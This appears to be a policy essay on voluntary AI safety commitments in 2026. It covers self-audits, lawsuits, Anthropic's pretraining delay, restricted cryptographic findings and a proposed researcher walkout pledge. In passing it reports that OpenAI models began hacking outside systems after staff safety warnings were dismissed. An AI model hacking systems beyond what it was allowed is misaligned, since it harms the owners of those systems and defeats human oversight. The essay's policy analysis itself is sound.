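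The companies will decide whether auditors are allowed to do it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and forensic experts scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them.

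The internal teams may see a problem but be unable to get it fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring would have added little, since the staff had already seen the problem. The American submarine programme dealt with this by giving people who did not control the schedule the power to withhold a safety certificate. Under the accord, the internal team is asked to make sure problems are fixed, but that may be hard for a team that answers to the executives who want the model released.

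The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed INPO. President Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Other federal checks are voluntary too. Google, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models by agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocates in September, complains that the government had not published its framework for reviewing such models.

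Lawsuits may supply some of the missing pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits made anesthetists' insurance expensive and gave their insurer a reason to ask questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with every regulation. He also thinks that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They seem right about AI in particular, because a company has little reason to fear damages if it expects either no accident or one that would destroy it.

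The signers will write the detailed standards themselves, at regular meetings. Writing their own standards worked for Harvard's anesthetists, whose insurer was paying for every injury, but not for the chemical companies, where nobody was.

### Do AI companies lose together?

The accident at Three Mile Island hurt all nuclear utilities, and AI companies face a similar risk. After the incidents of 2026, more people called for restrictions on the whole industry. But a scandal at one AI lab can also send customers to its rivals, whereas few households could switch to another utility after Three Mile Island.

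Investors also put pressure on AI companies, though it is not obvious in which direction. Martin thinks the stock market discourages companies from slowing down, and AI shares did fall in September after the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, so one morning's recovery is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

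Rivalry can even spread good practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This is only his account, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to get the job. But skilled researchers are scarce, and a lab that cannot hire them falls behind, which is a stronger sanction than Responsible Care ever used.

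Mutual inspection has barely begun. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They tested models already on sale. INPO's inspectors go inside nuclear plants, and the equivalent would be for OpenAI's staff to examine Anthropic's unreleased models and internal logs, which contain information a competitor would want.

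Outsiders could do it instead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has let evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The closest precedent is the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at reactors, though utilities, unlike Anthropic, cannot send the inspectors away.

Competition with China is a bigger obstacle to some measures than to others. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race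 could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. These are strong objections to a long pause by American companies alone, but much weaker objections to incident reports, audits and embedded evaluators, which take some staff time and cause some embarrassment but hardly reduce a company's lead.

### Two companies hold back

In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude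 model pretraining to January*.

Paul Berg set the precedent when he postponed his own experiment before asking other biologists to wait. They waited too, until they had agreed on rules. Anthropic's rivals have not promised to match its delay. The delay has an end date, although Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead over a rival three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, presumably because other companies would keep going.

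Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has really paused pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. That is plausible at a company whose staff have criticized it in public, but relying on employees is a weaker safeguard than having an inspector.

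Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". Parekh notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei could be posturing by asking for a rule at least four times stricter than his company's practice, but a company would also do this if it thought the longer wait was right and could not wait that long unless its competitors did too.

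OpenAI and Anthropic have held back information as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes how researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected a system in use. Anthropic shared them with the US government and industry before publishing, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. By December the two companies had restricted access to newer findings, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had reported these findings to the government and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

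This follows the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, except that no single maker can fix a weak cipher, which is built into countless products and takes years to replace. The two labs have also set no date for publishing, whereas Google's Project Zero sets a deadline. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but warns that discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few labs. If they spread, secrecy helps only while someone is working to replace the weak ciphers.

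### A pledge to walk out

The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signers, but signing committed them to nothing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something that would cost the signers more, in two steps:

1. A survey would ask employees of frontier labs whether they would accept any version of the pledge, and what stops them if not.
2. If enough would, a website would collect promises to stop work on making models more capable for some number of months, provided that a set number of people at every lab promised the same. The site would check each signer's employer but keep names secret until the condition was met, and publish only totals for unnamed labs.

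Stopping could mean taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and refusing to do anything but safety research. Anthropic's management has in effect arranged the last option for more than 100 people.

Engineers who object alone can lose their jobs, and in one case that Widder's team recorded, the company hired someone else. The pledge's secrecy and its condition address this problem because nobody has to object first. A report that Fudan University summarizes applies the same idea to the labs, which would pause together, across countries, and only with effective verification.

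The proposal is modeled on the biologists' agreement not to make mirror life. But mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, and most of the biologists could continue their other research, whereas AI researchers would be stopping the work their employers pay them to do. Those on certain American visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed, and staff at Chinese labs might face worse than dismissal. The website would also have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal describes this problem as unsolved.

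Requiring every lab to take part makes the condition hard to meet. The proposal lists seven labs, two of them Chinese. If each had a 50 percent chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others, all seven would reach it less than 1 percent of the time. Leaving out the Chinese labs raises that to about 3 percent, but the stoppage would then give those labs time to catch up. The real chance might be higher, since people would see the totals rise at other labs and be encouraged.

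According to the proposal, the pledge would help even if it failed, because a low total would show that the industry cannot regulate itself. But a low total might just as easily persuade the public that the researchers aren't very worried, when in fact they refused because they feared for their jobs. The survey is a safer first step because it would ask people why they refused.

Researchers may not have this power for long. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computers and data than on researchers. The proposal's author thought that labs still needed their staff, but agreed that the period in which a walkout could have a major effect may be ending. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 could count on their experiments stopping, but if AI systems do most of a lab's research, it might continue even if all the staff walked out.
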